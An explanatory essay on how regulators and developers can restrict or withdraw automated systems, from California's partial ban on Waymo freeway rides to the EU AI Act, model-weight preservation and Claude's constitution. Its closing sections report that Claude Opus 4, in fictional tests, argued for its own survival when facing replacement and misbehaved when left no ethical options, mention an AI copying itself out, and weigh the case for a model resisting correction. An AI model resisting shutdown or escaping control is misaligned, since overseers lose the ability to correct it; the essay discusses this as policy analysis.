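Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could formally discipline a driverless car company only by suspending or revoking its permit. It had acted against only two companies, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). One was Cruise, owned by General Motors. In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV didn't want to remove the whole service, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. That October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise was accused of showing officials a video of the crash but pausing it before the dragging. The DMV then took away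 its permit, and Cruise never again carried passengers without a driver.

The DMV could therefore get a partial restriction only if the company agreed to it. New regulations in April 2026 let the department impose one by limiting a company's fleet, area, hours or types of road, or by requiring a person in the car.

The California DMV soon used this power against Waymo. In May 2026 Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. The company paused its freeway service, changed its software and began restoring the service in late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's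 driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. Waymo said nobody had been hurt. It also paused driverless freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority, but continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

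Waymo claims that its robotaxis have 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 82 percent fewer injury crashes overall, according to Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned that the software keeps changing, so many of the miles behind these figures are weak evidence about today's cars. But an independent study also found a large advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

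Waymo's figures are averages over all kinds of road, so the DMV's complaint could still be valid even if the figures are exactly right. A car can be very safe on average and still be dangerous to a crew repairing a freeway at night. But the figures are a good argument against a full ban. Going by the company's numbers, a return to human drivers would have meant about three more injury crashes for every million miles.

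Suppose the city service is worth 90 to the public and the freeway service does net harm of 30. An official who can only ban both or do nothing should do nothing, because a ban would lose 90 of benefit to prevent 30 of harm. The freeway service then survives because it shares a permit with something people value. An official who can narrow the permit can keep the city service and end the freeway service. She also faces less opposition, since most riders can still use the rest of the service. Freeway rides had been open to the public in California for only a year, with a gap in the summer, so few people can have come to rely on them.

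The permit also put the burden of proof on Waymo. The restriction stays until the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the DMV has set no date for deciding. If the DMV had to lift the restriction after a month unless it could prove a continuing danger, Waymo would have much less reason to hurry.

The case is only a mild test of the will to correct, because the company cooperated and riders lost little. It doesn't show what the DMV would have done if the fault had affected every street. The order may also have been too narrow, since the same company's software drives in the city, where there are roadworks too. The main objection to adjustable permits is that a regulator with a mild option may keep choosing it after it has stopped working, and the DMV's corrections in May had already failed once.

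Narrow restrictions are also harder to supervise, because the regulator has to know what goes wrong and where. Before the new rules, the DMV learned about cars stuck in traffic only from social media and the news. Companies must now report such incidents.

A regulator could treat an AI model in much the same way, letting it answer questions but not run commands on other people's computers. This limit would be harder to enforce than one at a freeway entrance, though, because a person can copy the model's answer and run the command herself.

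### Substitutes and people who can manage without

When Uber left Austin in 2016, other apps took over much of its business. A city can't count on that happening, so someone has to check beforehand that a substitute works. Every few months, a hospital that relies on one AI system could send a day's work to another and see what goes wrong.

A substitute also needs enough spare capacity to take on the extra work. Suppose three companies can each handle 100 units of work and are each handling 90. If a regulator closes one, the other two can take on only 20 of its 90 units, so about a quarter of all the work stops. To cover the loss of any one company, all three would have to leave a third of their capacity idle, which is expensive when computing power is scarce. The main objection to relying on substitutes is that they may have the same flaw. Two products can run on the same model, and models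 from different companies may flatter users for the same reason. A substitute also doesn't help someone who wants one particular companion.

Keeping people who can do the work without the system avoids that problem. The US Naval Academy had stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, but brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Skills can fade quickly without practice. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before they began using AI. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

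Practicing without the system takes paid time, and the strongest objection to it is that people will sometimes do worse work than the machine would. If an AI system finds more cancers than a doctor, a hospital that switches it off one day a month will miss some that the system would have caught. The hospital can reduce the harm by having doctors examine patients first and then checking their work with the AI, though doctors who expect a second opinion may be less careful.

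### When the system has to go

Notice gives people time to find an alternative. Suppose 100,000 people use a system, and losing it overnight would cost each of them $50, but eight weeks' notice would reduce that to $10. Notice would then save them $4 million in total. If the flaw does $200,000 of damage a week, waiting eight weeks adds $1.6 million of damage, so giving notice is worth it. If it does $1 million a week, waiting adds $8 million, and the developer should shut the system down at once. Notice also gives opponents time to organise. OpenAI announced its second removal of GPT-4o in advance, and that removal drew larger protests than the first but, unlike the first, it lasted.

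Letting users export their data takes little effort and protects the work they have put in. Doubao, for example, gave people three months to save conversations with their AI characters. But saving the conversations doesn't preserve the character itself, and people can use exported material to rebuild the system elsewhere with the same flaw.

Temporary access to the old version lets the most dependent users leave gradually. However, the developer must run two systems, and the people who stay longest may be those the flaw harms most. Temporary access works much better for a flaw that does a little damage each week than for one that could cause a catastrophe on any day.

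Compensation can win over people whom no substitute would satisfy. In 1996 and 1997 Australia bought back about 650,000 guns that it had newly banned, and paid for them by temporarily raising a tax on income. Compensation is expensive, and paying owners of an unauthorized system rewards them for betting that nobody would enforce the law. A government could avoid rewarding that bet by paying only for purchases made before its first public warning. Money also doesn't replace everything people lose, and hardly any of the posts defending GPT-4o included a request for compensation.

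### Legal powers over AI models

Officials need legal power to restrict or withdraw an AI model. The European Union's AI Act grants that power, but the main AI safety laws in California and New York don't.

| Law | Power over a model already in use | What developers must disclose or report | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | Technical documents, and serious incidents for the most capable models | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
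| California's SB 53 | None | A safety plan, and critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | A safety plan, and critical safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began in August 2026. The Commission can demand information and test a model itself. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or take it off the market, and can fine a developer that refuses. Before asking for any of these measures, it may hold talks with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding, so a milder correction than withdrawal is available.

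National authorities in the EU can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a finished AI product that breaks the rules and endangers people, usually within 15 working days. If a high-risk product complies with every rule but is still dangerous, they can require the company to deal with the danger. The second power matters for misaligned systems because they may have all the permits they need.

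California's DMV removed Waymo's cars from the freeway six days after the Burlingame incident. SB 53 gives no official a similar power over chatbots. It lets the state's attorney general seek fines if a developer breaks its own published safety plan or hides an incident. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a harmful practice under more general laws, such as unfair competition law, but would have to win the case first.

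Both states considered going further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a large model, to build in the ability to shut it down. The bill also required them to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, so its drafters had thought about dependence. The governor vetoed the bill. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators later agreed to drop that rule.

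Disclosure can still strengthen the will to correct a system. An official who receives several reports of the same hidden failure has evidence to show users who have noticed nothing wrong. Reporting is also much less of a burden than approval and delays nothing. But the official may only be able to publish the reports, and a $1 million fine is small for companies that earn billions.

### What developers have promised

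Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every model the company has released publicly or uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it and records its preferences, though it doesn't promise to act on them. Its reasons include the downsides for users who value a particular model and the speculative possibility that models have interests of their own. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole process.

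Keeping a model's weights makes its withdrawal reversible. A developer that isn't sure whether a flaw is serious can withdraw the model, investigate, and restore it if the alarm was false. This should make it easier to act early. But it also gives users a reason to keep campaigning, since they know the developer could restore the model at any time.

In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström objects that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights covers models it shouldn't. If Anthropic had to shut down a dangerous AI, keeping the weights might be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or the AI could copy itself out. He thinks such an emergency is likely enough that Anthropic shouldn't have made the promise. A reader's reply suggests storing dangerous models offline and in isolation, as laboratories store the last samples of smallpox. This would remove most of the danger from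 hackers, but someone would still have to decide who may access the models.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on models that nobody has built yet. Its writers, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, call for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding.

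They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to track progress towards a limit. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure a week earlier. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score means better prediction. Perplexity is only a rough guide to ability, because further training can make a model much better at carrying out long tasks without making it any better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more capable.

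Limits like these would apply before anyone depended on the new model, which is when they are easiest to enforce. But the proposal is voluntary, and the companies that would set the limits also profit from exceeding them. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if the companies agree on a number and let outsiders check it, but they haven't done so yet. A limit on capability also wouldn't prevent people from depending on models below it, such as GPT-4o, which was far from superintelligent when OpenAI had trouble withdrawing it.

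### Claude's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document that describes how the company wants its models to think and behave and that it uses to train them. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown.

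The rule against resisting correction applies even if Claude correctly concludes that resisting would do good. Anthropic admits that following the rule may therefore mean losing some good outcomes: "We hope these costs are small, but they might not be." It accepts them because it thinks AI systems that escape human control at all are too dangerous "given our current ability to understand and verify AI motivation, behavior, and reasoning".

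Suppose a model sometimes becomes convinced that it should resist a correction, and that resisting does 20 times as much harm when the model is wrong as it does good when the model is right. Resisting then does more good than harm on average only if the model is right more than 20 times out of 21, or about 95 percent of the time. Some future model may be that reliable. But a model with subtly bad values would be just as convinced, and people can't yet tell the two apart well enough to let either decide.

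The objection is that the rule gives up real benefits if the model is reliable. At 99 percent reliability, a model that always accepted correction would forgo an average of 0.79 each time (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20). A single loss could be much larger if, for example, frightened officials switched off a system that was about to prevent an epidemic. Anthropic's answer is partly that the rule is temporary, since it expects to give models more freedom as methods for checking their values improve. Someone who thinks that companies and governments often make worse decisions than a good AI would may still think the rule gives up too much.

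Writing the rule down also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Anthropic reports that in tests that predate the constitution and used fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement. It preferred ethical means, but misbehaved when the testers left it none.

Even a model that follows the rule perfectly solves only part of the problem. Claude would let Anthropic shut it down, but Anthropic would still have to decide to do so and disappoint the customers who pay for it.
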